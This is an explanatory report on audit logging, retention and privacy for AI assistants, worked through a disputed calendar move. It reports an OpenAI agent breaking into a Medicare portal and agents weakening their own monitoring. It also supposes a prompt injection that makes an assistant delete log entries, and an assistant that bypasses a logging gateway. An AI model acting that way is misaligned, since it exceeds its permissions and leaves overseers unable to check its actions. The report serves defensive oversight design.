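By Korman's account, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but declined to give it a CVE number, a public identifier for security flaws, because customers didn't have to install the fix themselves. On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Korman objected that organisations use these logs to investigate incidents, provide evidence in lawsuits and meet legal duties, such as those under American health privacy law.

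Korman had the better argument, because an automatic fix makes new entries complete but doesn't restore the missing ones, and customers can't allow for a gap they don't know about. If an organisation still has exported logs from before 18 August 2025, a file's absence from them is not good evidence that Copilot never read it. The gap may go back at least a year further, since heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, pointed out the faulty logging at a security conference in August 2024.

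A hash chain would not have exposed the gap, because nobody had altered the log. Other entries might not have exposed it either. Korman explains that when Copilot reads a file for a user, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access. If the Copilot record left out the file, the auditor had no ordinary access entry to compare it with.

### Testing a log with known actions

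*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports a separate logging gap in Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles, a researcher at the monitoring company Datadog, created a test agent, changed its settings and checked 24 hours later whether the log had recorded these actions. The log lacked four kinds of event listed in Microsoft's documentation: publishing an agent, sharing it, changing how users sign in to it, and changing its own logging settings. Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of the change.

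Microsoft had fixed all four by October 2025, but when Datadog tested again in November, two were missing. As of March 2026, they still appeared only some of the time, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the fault. An operator should therefore repeat such tests, especially after updates.

If a log loses a share *p* of its entries at random, the chance that *n* test actions all appear is (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1% go missing, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of noticing at least one loss. Knowles's first test needed far fewer because the log left out whole kinds of event. The operator of Ana's assistant should test each kind of action at least once, including reads, refused requests and changes to the logging settings.

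### Comparing the harness's log with the service's

Tests show how well the log works in general. To find out whether it is complete for 2 March, the auditor can compare it with the calendar service's own log:

| Harness's log | Service's log | What the auditor should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Review moved to 16:00 | Review moved to 16:00 | The two support each other |
| No entry | Review moved to 16:00 by the assistant's program | The harness's log is incomplete, or someone else used the assistant's access |
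| Review moved to 16:00 | No entry | The service's entry is late or missing, or the harness wrongly recorded a failed request as a success |
| Review moved to 15:00 | Review moved to 16:00 | At least one entry is false, or they describe different edits |

An auditor can learn more by comparing the service's log with the harness's over a longer period than the few minutes in dispute. If the service lists 215 edits by the assistant in a month and the harness lists 212, the three unmatched edits may show what kind of action the harness fails to record. Some entries may also be missing because the operator deleted them, as its retention policy required.

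This comparison can reveal both false and missing entries, but only for events that both sides record. The auditor can't use the Exchange and Google Calendar logs to confirm the 09:00:45 read or an approval given in the assistant's own app. To check for an approval, the auditor would need a record from Ana's side, such as the app's history on her phone.

The two logs also need to be independent. If one company runs both the assistant and the calendar, a single fault could affect both, and the same staff may be able to change them. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design checks the agent's records against separate records from the services, but they acknowledge that it can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

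### Keeping the log out of the assistant's reach

The assistant must not be able to change the log. Suppose the harness saves the log among Ana's files, which the assistant can delete. If Ana asks it to clear out old files, it could delete the log without meaning to hide anything. A prompt injection in an invitation could also make the assistant delete particular entries. A hash stored elsewhere would reveal the loss but couldn't restore the entries.

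The harness should send each entry to storage that the assistant has no permission to change, through an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them. The assistant should also have no permission to change the settings that turn logging on and off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Sharif's draft lets an agent write its own records at the two lowest trust levels. From the third level up, it recommends a separate recorder, such as a *gateway*, a program that all the agent's requests pass through. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, has the log's operator sign the records so that the agent can't forge them.

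Neither arrangement protects Ana from the operator. If the provider runs the gateway and Ana is claiming damages, the provider has an incentive to leave out or alter records, although Sharif argues that a separate recorder has none. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, points out more generally that operators can change the logs they control, and proposes that an independent party hold the evidence. Sharif suggests that a compliance team or outside auditor keep a second, append-only copy and compare it with the working copy every hour or day.

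A gateway can record only the requests that pass through it. If Ana's assistant can also open her calendar in a browser, or run a command that contacts the calendar service directly, it can make changes that the gateway doesn't record. The operator can prevent this by giving only the gateway the calendar credentials and keeping the assistant out of any browser where Ana is signed in.

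## How long may the record be kept, and who may read it?

A complete log that nobody can alter is also a detailed record of Ana's life. To explain why the assistant moved the budget review, the harness has to save the text of what the assistant read, and nobody can tell in advance which reads will matter. Along with Thursday's two meetings, it saves her clinic appointment, a colleague's email about a divorce and the client's complaints about a supplier. The colleague and the client are in the log even though only Ana chose to use an assistant.

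The log can also hold many copies of one private fact. Suppose the clinic appointment goes into Ana's calendar four weeks ahead, and the assistant lists her events for the month ahead four times a day. The harness then saves 112 replies that mention the appointment, and they stay in the log even if Ana deletes it from her calendar.

The assistant's own writing further mixes work and personal information. Arnold & Porter give the example of a morning briefing that ranks a client deadline next to a pediatrician appointment. Anyone who obtains the briefing because of the deadline also gets the appointment, unless someone redacts the briefing entry by entry.

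### Problems that surface late

The main reason to keep the record is that people often discover a problem long after it happened. Ana's auditor started after seven days. News of a 2026 breach of an Australian government website took nearly three months to reach the agency concerned.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email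 the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The government announced the breach on 24 September.

The table compares those dates with three possible retention periods for a server log:

| Event | Days since the breach | 30-day log | 90-day log | 180-day log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has documented the breach | 54 | Gone | 36 days left | 126 days left |
| OpenAI emails the agency | 83 | Gone | 7 days left | 97 days left |
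| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 | Gone | 2 days left | 92 days left |
| The government announces the breach | 97 | Gone | Gone | 83 days left |

With a 90-day log, the agency would have had a week to find the email, understand it and copy the entries. OpenAI attributed the delay between finding the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That work may have been necessary, but it took 29 days, during which the agency didn't know it had anything to preserve.

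*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Services Australia's own systems missed the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. OpenAI could find the breach in August only because it still had evidence from June. It said its review had found no sign of access to patient records, which is plausible because the defence minister said the portal holds only aggregated data. But if Services Australia no longer had its own logs from 19 June, it would have to rely largely on OpenAI, whose agent broke in, for an account of what the agent did there.

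Some faults of personal assistants, such as a false memory, could take even longer to surface. An operator may also learn of a new kind of fault and want to search old records for it, as OpenAI did.

A short retention period also favours whoever sets it. If the provider of Ana's assistant deletes everything after 30 days, it can answer any later complaint by saying that no evidence exists. Neither Ana nor the provider can then use the log to show whether she approved the move. Deleting a log too early is harder to correct than keeping it too long, because the operator can't recover a deleted log.

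### Logs that companies throw away

Many companies discard logs simply to save money. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports a Dynatrace survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Half of the organisations drop or never collect an average of 86% of their logs, even after filtering and aggregation. On average, a large enterprise spends nearly $2.5 million a year on logging tools, and two-thirds of respondents said their approach to managing logs now costs more than it is worth.

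Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so it benefits if companies worry about missing logs. Many log entries are near-identical reports that nothing went wrong, so the 86% figure doesn't mean that investigators lose 86% of what they need.

But an ordinary calendar read looks like one of those entries. To save money, teams often keep only a sample of common events. If the operator of Ana's assistant had kept one routine read in ten, there's a 90% chance it would have discarded the reply from 09:00:45, because nothing about that reply seemed unusual at the time.

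Companies also overestimate what logs they have. Brandy Wityak, who handles incidents for the security company LevelBlue, describes clients who promised logs but came back three days later unable to find them, and others who had never stored them. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Wityak says firewall records of connections to AI services are often the first to disappear. Those records could show that an employee's personal AI assistant was contacting its provider from the office network, but not what the assistant read.

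### Why delete it anyway?

If the operator keeps a year of Ana's log, someone who steals one password may get a year of her mail, meetings and payments, already sorted by time. Access rules reduce the risk, but they have to be enforced every day the log exists, even after managers or owners change and people think of new uses for the data. An employer that collected the log to investigate mistakes might later use it to check who takes long lunches or who has been writing to a union.

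Courts can also override an operator's promises to delete data. The New York court's order of May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's output logs covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete, and data that privacy laws might have required it to delete. Those users were not parties to the copyright case and had no reason to expect it to affect them. The order could not apply to conversations that OpenAI had already erased, so early deletion gave users protection that a privacy policy could not.

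Almost none of this exposure helps an audit. If auditors only ever need the records of one action in 10,000, the operator has kept private data about the other 9,999 without using it. The people in those records bear the risk, while the benefit goes mainly to the operator and the few users who have a dispute.

A simple model shows how the balance changes with time. Suppose half of all problems surface within 30 days, half of the remainder in the next 30, and so on. The chance that the log still covers a problem when it surfaces is then:

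P(R) = 1 − 2^(−R/30)

Keeping the log for 30 days covers 50% of problems, 90 days covers 87.5%, and 180 days covers 98.4%. Going from 90 to 180 days doubles the amount of private data at risk but covers only 11 percentage points more of the problems. The real share of problems that surface late is probably higher, because some lawsuits begin years after the event, and those may be the most serious cases.

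That makes it hard to justify keeping everything for one long period. The operator could keep brief entries about what the assistant changed for much longer than the full text of what it read. It could also stop deleting records from the relevant days as soon as someone complains, which would preserve Ana's evidence without keeping everyone else's records.

### The EU AI Act's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act has specific rules about logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for *deployers*, the organisations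 that use the system. Someone who uses an assistant purely for personal purposes is not a deployer.

Both six-month rules apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither requires anyone to save the full text of each tool's reply. An operator could comply with a log showing that the assistant read the calendar at 09:00:45 and moved a meeting at 09:02:00, if that made the system traceable enough for its purpose. The auditor still wouldn't know which times the assistant had seen in the calendar.

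None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and the management of workers. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

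Even then, an ordinary calendar assistant may fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss a tool that schedules job interviews from the company's calendars and the candidates' availability. The Commission would exempt this tool, even though recruitment is on the sensitive list, because it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't influence who gets the job. The draft also excludes everyday decisions about workers that don't materially alter their rights or obligations, such as the time of a lunch break within a shift, and moving a budget review by two hours seems even less significant.

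The answer could change if Ana's employer gave the assistant more to do. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) lists a desk and room-booking tool as not high-risk, but a scheduler that assigns shifts by workers' punctuality and ratings as high-risk. A system on the sensitive list loses the exemption for procedural tasks if it profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability. An assistant that scheduled interviews and also noted which candidates were slow to reply could therefore become high-risk.

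### What European data protection law allows

An assistant that handles personal data in the EU usually comes under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whatever its class under the AI Act. The GDPR's *storage limitation* rule sets no fixed number of days, but it allows an organisation to keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The provider of Ana's assistant might justify keeping full replies for 90 days to investigate complaints, but would find it harder to justify keeping them for ten years in case they became useful.

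The GDPR also gives people the right to *access* data about them. Ana can ask for a copy of her data in the log, and the organisation normally has one month to answer. The copy must not harm other people's rights, so the organisation may have to remove some of what the client or Ana's colleague wrote. The client's staff have the same right to their own data.

If the log lasts only 30 days, some entries may be deleted before the one-month limit for answering a request is up. Suppose Ana asks for her data on 9 March. The answer is due by 9 April, but the entries from 2 March expire on 1 April. If she needs them for a legal claim, she can also ask for *restriction*, which means that the organisation keeps the data but stops using it for most other purposes. She should make both requests at the same time.

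Under the right to *erasure*, people can ask an organisation to delete data about them, for example because it no longer needs the data. The organisation can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or has a legal duty to keep it. If the client's organiser asks for erasure on 5 March, before anyone has complained about the move, the provider would have to explain why it still needs the organiser's details. By 10 March, Ana's complaint would give the provider a much better reason to keep them.

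The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 on what people can learn about who has looked at their data. The case, *Pankki S*, concerned an employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer. In 2014, the employee learned that colleagues had looked at their customer data several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after being dismissed, the employee asked the bank who had looked at the data, when and why. The bank refused to name its staff.

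The court held that people have a right to know when and why someone consulted their data, even if this happened before the GDPR took effect, as long as they made the request afterwards. They have no general right to the names of employees who consulted the data under the employer's authority and on its instructions. The employer must give the names only if the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively, and it must take the employees' own rights into account.

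Under the ruling, Ana could ask when and why the provider's staff opened her log. The client's organiser could perhaps ask Ana's employer when and why the assistant read the organiser's details. The court's reason for protecting names would not apply to software, so the employer might have little reason to hide that the reader was an assistant. *Pankki S* does not settle that point, because the readers at the bank were people.

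The request in that case came more than four years after the reads. A log of who opened a record can therefore matter long after the record is due for deletion. But the log also contains personal data and needs a retention period too.

### American duties to preserve evidence

In American civil litigation, a party has a duty to preserve evidence once it knows, or reasonably should know, that a lawsuit is coming. This duty can override an ordinary deletion schedule. *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026), an article on the law firm blog Subject to Inquiry, warns that many AI services delete data within 30 days, so a company that takes five weeks to send out instructions to preserve it may already have lost it.

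Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic data and nobody can restore or replace it, a court may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The court may impose harsher measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable or deciding the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

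Because of the words "restore or replace", the loss of Ana's employer's log of the move might have no consequences if Exchange still had the meeting's old and new times. The calendar reply from 09:00:45 could be much harder to replace, because Exchange doesn't record what it sent to the assistant.

The OpenAI order is the best-known example of a court applying these duties to an AI provider. OpenAI's obligation to save new logs ended in September 2025, but the logs it had already set aside remained available for the case. Subject to Inquiry argues that the order's reasoning may extend to companies that only license an AI tool, though courts could treat these companies differently because they have less control over the data.

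Keeping a log also raises the question of who can demand to read it. American law protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers (*privilege*) and much of the material prepared for a lawsuit (*work product*). In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Rakoff held that neither protection covered 31 documents a defendant had generated with a consumer AI tool. The defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality under the tool's privacy policy, and had waived privilege over advice from lawyers by entering it into the tool.

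Arnold & Porter's *AI Confidentiality and the Scope of Privilege* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to address AI and attorney privileges directly. The decision is one trial court's ruling about one tool's terms, and a business version with stronger confidentiality promises might lead to a different result. The risk applies to both sides of a workplace dispute. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* gives the example of an employee who asks ChatGPT how to bring a retaliation claim before seeing a lawyer.

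An always-on assistant makes the problem harder to avoid. The defendant in *Heppner* chose to enter the lawyers' advice, but Ana's assistant may read and summarise an email from her lawyer while sorting her inbox, without her deciding that it should. Arnold & Porter say no court has tested whether this waives privilege, but that *Heppner* suggests a real risk. Keeping the assistant away from her lawyer's emails would be safer than trying to remove them from the log later.

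### When the employer has only half the record

Suppose Ana connected a personal AI assistant to her work account herself. Her employer then has the calendar entry and the sent mail, but not her instructions, the assistant's memory or its approval records. The same can happen with a small errand. In Arnold & Porter's example, an employee's agent orders lunch for her and a client, then drafts the reimbursement claim. If someone later disputes the expense, the company has the claim but not the record of what she told the agent to buy.

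American rules require a party to produce evidence in its "possession, custody, or control". Control can include data that another company stores, if the party has the legal right or practical ability to get it. An employer that buys an assistant for its staff often has a contract that lets it export the data or change the deletion settings, but it usually has no contract with the provider of Ana's personal assistant.

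The employer's staff handbook might still give it a claim to business data in employees' personal accounts. HaystackID's *eDiscovery Lessons for 2026* reports that courts have reached inconsistent results on similar terms for personal phones, depending on the exact wording. If broad wording gives the employer a right to the data, a court may also expect the employer to preserve it, even though the employer can't see the account or turn off automatic deletion.

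As soon as a dispute seems likely, the employer's most practical step is to ask Ana to stop any automatic deletion and export the entries from 2 March. She may reasonably object to handing over the whole history, which includes her mail, payments and medical appointments. An independent reviewer could extract the work entries, but would still have to read the private ones to separate them.

Employers could avoid the split by banning personal assistants and supplying one of their own. They would then control the retention period and could obtain the instruction of 20 February directly. But Ana's employer might read every conversation she had with the assistant, so she would have good reason not to mention the clinic appointment to it.

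### Protecting the record without deleting all of it

Operators can make a record less revealing and still keep some of its value. These methods would leave different evidence for Ana's auditor on 9 March:

| Method | What the auditor can recover | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting titles, names and free text before saving | That two meetings overlapped in the 09:00:45 reply, and that the assistant moved one | Who the other meeting was with, and any text that influenced the assistant |
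| Saving a keyed hash instead of the reply | Whether a rebuilt copy of the reply is correct | The reply itself, if nobody can rebuild it |
| Encrypting each person's data separately, then destroying the client's key | The budget review's time and Ana's instruction | The client call's time |
| Logging every access to the full record | Everything | Nothing |

*Redaction at recording time* means software removes private details before the harness writes an entry. Ana's Thursday might become "meeting A, 14:00–15:00; meeting B, 14:30–15:30". An auditor can still detect the stale read from this, provided the software also calls the budget review "meeting A" when recording that the assistant moved it. If the software chose new labels for every entry, the auditor could not tell which meeting had moved.

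Redaction software has to remove what seems safe to discard before anyone knows what went wrong. If an attacker hid an instruction in an event's description, redaction would remove the evidence along with the private text. If "client call" became "meeting B", the auditor also couldn't repeat the assistant's decision faithfully, because a model might treat the original title as more important. Redaction can also leave enough to identify someone. A weekly gap from 08:00 to 09:00 followed by a taxi from a clinic may reveal a course of treatment even without a title.

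Replacing the text with an ordinary hash protects it less than it seems to, because anyone can guess the text, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. A week has 672 quarter-hours, so there are 672² = 451,584 possible pairs of start times for two meetings. A thief who knew the rest of the reply could try them all on a laptop in about a second.

A *keyed hash* prevents this by mixing in a secret key:

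t = HMAC(k, m)

Here m is the text, k is the key, t is the value saved in the log, and HMAC is a standard way to combine the text and key. A thief who has t but not k can't test guesses at the text. An auditor who has the key can still check a copy of the reply rebuilt from the calendar's history. If that history has expired, the auditor can test likely replies, but a single unknown detail, such as a random event number, would make this impractical.

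Anyone who holds the key can test guesses too, so it matters who has it. If the provider keeps the key next to the log, a thief may take both. If only Ana's employer has it, the provider can't check its own log without asking the employer. Identical replies also give identical values under the same key, so someone without the key could still see that two reads returned the same text.

*Separate encryption keys* let the operator keep the full text until someone asks for its deletion. The harness encrypts each person's data with a different key and stores the keys apart from the log. To erase the client's details, the operator destroys the client's key, which makes the details unreadable in the log and every backup. This is much easier than finding and editing each copy. If the operator built its hash chain from the encrypted text, the chain can still be verified after the key is destroyed.

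The method depends on dividing the data correctly. A single calendar reply can contain Ana's meeting, the client's call and a colleague's name, so the harness needs to encrypt the parts with separate keys. If it used one key for the whole reply, erasing the client's details would also erase the budget review's old time. An email from the client about Ana concerns both of them, so the operator would have to decide whose key protects it.

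Destroying a key also doesn't affect copies outside the encrypted log. If the assistant had saved "client call clashes with budget review on Thursday" as a memory, that note would remain readable unless the harness had encrypted it with the client's key too. An administrator who exported the reply on 4 March would still have it, and anyone who had copied the key could still decrypt the reply in the log. Operators therefore have to track summaries, exports and key backups as carefully as the log.

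In Ana's case, the timing of the client's request would matter most. If the operator destroyed the key on 5 March, the auditor would see that the assistant had read two meetings, but one of the times would be unreadable. Exchange's copies might still supply it. If the operator had paused deletion because Ana had already complained, the auditor could read the times of both meetings.

*Logged access* records who opened which entries, when and for what stated reason, but it hides nothing from an authorised reader. It can show Ana that on 6 March, three days before any audit began, someone at the provider read her clinic appointment. It works only if someone checks the access log and the readers can't edit it. It also doesn't track exported copies, so an administrator can read a file saved on a laptop any number of times without adding to the access log. A viewing tool that shows only the entries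 for the disputed minutes and doesn't allow downloads would make the access log more useful and leave less data to misuse.

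## What should be recorded each time an assistant acts?

A log can list every action and still leave out what an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query and the data returned. The paper separates *coverage*, whether the relevant actions appear in the log at all, from *fidelity*, whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. A log that recorded only when the assistant read Ana's calendar and when it made the move would have complete coverage but low fidelity.

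The harness could copy the whole account before every action, save references to versions the services keep, or save exactly what the assistant received.

### Copying the whole account

A full snapshot taken just before 09:02:00 would show the budget review on Thursday at 14:00 and the client call already on Friday. It would also show things the assistant never looked at, such as an empty Wednesday afternoon, so an auditor could use it to answer questions nobody had thought of in March.

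*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of coding agents that do more than their task requires, uses a version of this design. The researchers' software hashes all the files before and after each run, keeps a full copy of the directory afterwards, and logs the agent's actions through two separate channels. They can then apply a new test to an old run without rerunning the agent. Hashes are enough to record the state before the run if the researchers still have the files they gave the agent. Ana's mailbox has no such copy, so her harness would have to save the contents rather than just hashes.

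For Ana's move, though, a snapshot alone would make it look as if the assistant had invented the clash.

### Saving references to versions

If the log stores references, the entry for 09:00:45 might contain only "budget review, version b1; client call, version c1". That would be enough to reveal the stale read if the client call was at version c2 by 09:02:00, and the private text would stay in the calendar.

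The design fails when the service deletes an old version or provides no way to fetch it. Google Calendar's etags, for example, can't be used to fetch old versions. A search result may have no version identifier.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security system for agents, addresses a similar problem. Before a tool call runs, it saves each argument either in full or as a reference to a fixed version, and it blocks the call if it can do neither. A harness could apply a milder rule to reads and save the full text whenever it can't get a reference that someone could use later.

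### Saving what the assistant received

A copy of the 09:00:45 reply shows the overlap even after the calendar's history has expired, but it doesn't include the client's later update or anything the assistant didn't ask for.

A narrower version saves only the facts on which a decision depended. Auditable's *LIVE*, part of an open-source audit tool, works this way. For a payment, the developer might choose to save the remaining budget and the list of approved suppliers. The developer also writes a rule for when a payment is justified, and the tool later applies that rule to both the saved facts and the current ones:

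| Justified on the saved facts? | Justified on the current facts? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes | Allow |
| Yes | No | Roll back |
| No | No | Block |

If the rule can't decide, the tool refers the case to a person.

Suppose the rule for Ana's calendar is that the assistant may move a meeting that clashes with another. The saved facts contain a clash and the current calendar doesn't, so the tool's verdict is to roll back. If the tool ran at 09:02:00, that verdict would expose the stale read. But on 9 March, the verdict would be the same even if the assistant had rightly resolved a real clash and the client had moved the call a day later, on Tuesday. The tool compares the decision with the data at the time of the check, so a late check can't distinguish an assistant that used old data from one whose data changed afterwards. The tool also can't detect the ignored instruction unless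 the developer's rule covers it.

| Design | What it answers about Ana's move | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | What the whole calendar held just before the move | Doesn't show what the assistant had read |
| References to versions | Which versions the assistant had read | Useless for the contents once the service deletes them |
| Copy of what the assistant received | Whether the assistant saw a clash | Doesn't show later changes or data the assistant didn't request |

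Ana's auditor needs the copy of the reply and evidence that the call had moved. That evidence can come from the calendar's history or from a second read just before the change.

### How much storage each design needs

The following figures are for one user whose assistant takes 200 actions a day, every day of the year. They assume 20 kilobytes of tool replies per action, ten references of 100 bytes each, a context of 400 kilobytes (about 100,000 tokens), a 10-gigabyte mailbox and no compression.

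| What the harness saves for each action | Per action | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 1 KB | 200 KB | 73 MB |
| Tool replies | 20 KB | 4 MB | 1.5 GB |
| The full context | 400 KB | 80 MB | 29 GB |
| The full mailbox | 10 GB | 2 TB | 730 TB |

A year of one user's tool replies would fit on a cheap memory stick. An operator that deleted them after 90 days would hold only 360 megabytes per user at any time. Privacy is therefore a better reason than cost to limit these records.

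Copying the mailbox takes 500,000 times as much space as copying the replies, and it is also too slow. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, each copy would take 80 seconds, longer than the 75 seconds between the first and last events in Ana's case. The mailbox could change while the harness was copying it, and 200 copies would keep the connection busy for almost four and a half hours a day.

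### Storing identical content once

Most of these copies repeat one another. A harness can avoid saving the same text twice by storing each piece under its hash. When a new piece's hash matches one already stored, the harness saves only a reference to the existing copy.

Storing each piece only once saves the most space for the full context, because each decision usually has nearly the same context as the one before. Suppose that only 20 of a context's 400 kilobytes are new each time, and that the harness lists the 50 pieces in each context by their 32-byte hashes. A year of contexts then takes about 1.6 gigabytes instead of 29. That is little more than the tool replies take, and it lets the operator show exactly what the model was given.

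The storage needed for the mailbox shrinks even more. If 50 megabytes of mail are new or changed each day, the contents take 10 gigabytes at the start and about 18 more over the year. But each snapshot also needs a list of its messages. For 100,000 messages, each list takes 3.2 megabytes, so 73,000 lists add 234 gigabytes. A Merkle tree would avoid most of that, because successive snapshots could share the unchanged branches. The harness would still have to reread the whole mailbox each time to find the changes, unless the mail service supplied a list of them.

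If the calendar puts the current time in every reply, no two replies have the same hash, even when no meeting has changed, so the harness stores each one separately. To avoid this, the harness should split each reply into events before hashing. Ana's clinic appointment would then be stored once, rather than in 112 separate replies. That makes it easier to delete, but deleting it removes it from all 112 records, including any the operator has a duty to preserve.

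### The eight transfers in a harness

Storing tool replies doesn't show what happens to the text afterwards. The harness may summarise it, turn it into a memory or pass it to a sub-agent, and it can lose an instruction or the name of a source each time. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves information between four stores:

- The *working context* is what the model receives for a decision, together with calculations that the server has saved for it.
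- The *session history* is the full transcript of one run, kept outside the context.
- *Persistent memory* holds notes from earlier runs.
- The *environment* is whatever the assistant acts on, such as Ana's calendar.

Approvals and the audit log stay outside all four, so undoing part of a session can't erase the evidence of what happened in it.

Shah and Kathrotia identify eight kinds of transfer and list what the harness should record at each:

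| Transfer | Example from Ana's case | Main things to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The calendar's reply enters the context | Source, hash, and labels for trust and sensitivity; the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions and memories | Hashes of the instructions, tool descriptions and memories; which memories it admitted |
| Compaction | A summary replaces the message of 20 February | Which instructions and identifiers it kept or dropped; a pointer to the full transcript |
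| Memory write | The assistant notes that Ana prefers late meetings | Source, writer, authority and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | A model merges several notes into one | Sources and authority; which older notes it replaced |
| Action | The assistant moves the review | Tool, arguments, the inputs behind them, time, and any approval |
| Delegation | The main assistant passes the clash to a sub-agent | The task, data and permissions it passed on; the result |
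| Rollback | The harness undoes a failed attempt | Which versions of the data, transcript, memory and server state it restored; effects it could not undo |

All eight use one record format, and hashes link the records in a chain. The full text is kept in a separate store with its own access controls. Ordinary code can do most of the checks, such as whether a sub-agent received more permissions than its parent had. Checking whether a summary kept the meaning of an instruction requires a model, and an attacker's text could mislead that model too.

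The action record also includes the number of times the harness has used each approval. If Ana approves one payment and the harness crashes and restarts, the harness might pay twice on the same approval. If the log showed only "approved" next to each payment, both would look legitimate.

The rollback record covers a fault that would not show up even in a perfect copy of the context. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, calculations that the server had saved from a cancelled attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Clearing the saved calculations fixed every case. An auditor would need to know whether the server had kept them, but commercial providers may not reveal this. If they don't, the harness can only record the answer as unknown.

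### A test on 240 runs

To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia built a recorder in Python and created 240 runs of several steps each. Half were harmless and included approved actions, compactions and clean rollbacks. The other half contained planted faults, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

- text that carried a hidden instruction and a false source
- a user's instruction lost in compaction
- a memory with more authority than its source
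- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old calculations on the server
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or used untrusted data

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with events in the style of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. Converted from percentages to numbers of runs, the results were:

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected (of 120) | Harmless runs flagged (of 120) | Faults traced to the right step (of 120) |
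|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style events | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Full transfer records | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The OpenTelemetry-style events had no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked suspicious. In all ten faults that ordinary code missed, a summary had weakened an instruction by paraphrasing it.

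Of the fields removed from the full records, the links from each piece of text to its source mattered most for finding the cause of a fault. With the full records, 118 faults were traced to the right step. That number fell to 58 without the source links, to 78 without the approval and server details, and to 100 without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite.

The recorder added little delay. Across 20,000 operations, the median delay was 82 microseconds for compaction and between 12 and 22 microseconds for each of the other transfers. The average record took 524 bytes. If each of Ana's 200 daily actions involved five transfers, a year of records would take about 190 megabytes, excluding the full text. The timings exclude checks that need a model call, such as checking a summary for lost instructions. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that nobody has measured the cost or accuracy of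 that check on real failures.

Designers can use their own test to show that a method works on the faults they had in mind. Here, the test shows that the proposed fields contain enough information to find six known kinds of fault, at least when the harness records those fields correctly. The results with fields removed are useful for the same reason, and the timings measure the software directly.

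The 98% detection rate is much weaker evidence about real use. Shah and Kathrotia wrote the recorder, planted the faults and chose the checks, so the faults match the fields it records. Some of the older formats' low scores were inevitable, because a log with no field for the server's saved calculations can't show that someone forgot to clear them. The 120 harmless runs produced no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 2.5%, even if those runs resemble real ones. In a stronger test, outsiders would plant faults in live assistants without telling the designers what they were.

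None of the six faults is a stale read. The proposed observation record includes a hash and a time but not the service's version identifier, which Ana's auditor would want added.

### What tracing software records by default

Many developers already use *tracing* software, which records each step a program takes so that they can find errors and delays. Whether a trace would help Ana's auditor depends largely on the software's default settings.

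OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines common names for the details of model and tool calls. By default, software that follows these conventions shouldn't record instructions, inputs or outputs. Recording a tool's name is recommended, but its arguments and results are recorded only if someone turns that on. All this text is left out by default because of its size and the private information in it. A default trace of Ana's case would show that a calendar tool ran twice, and perhaps how long it took.

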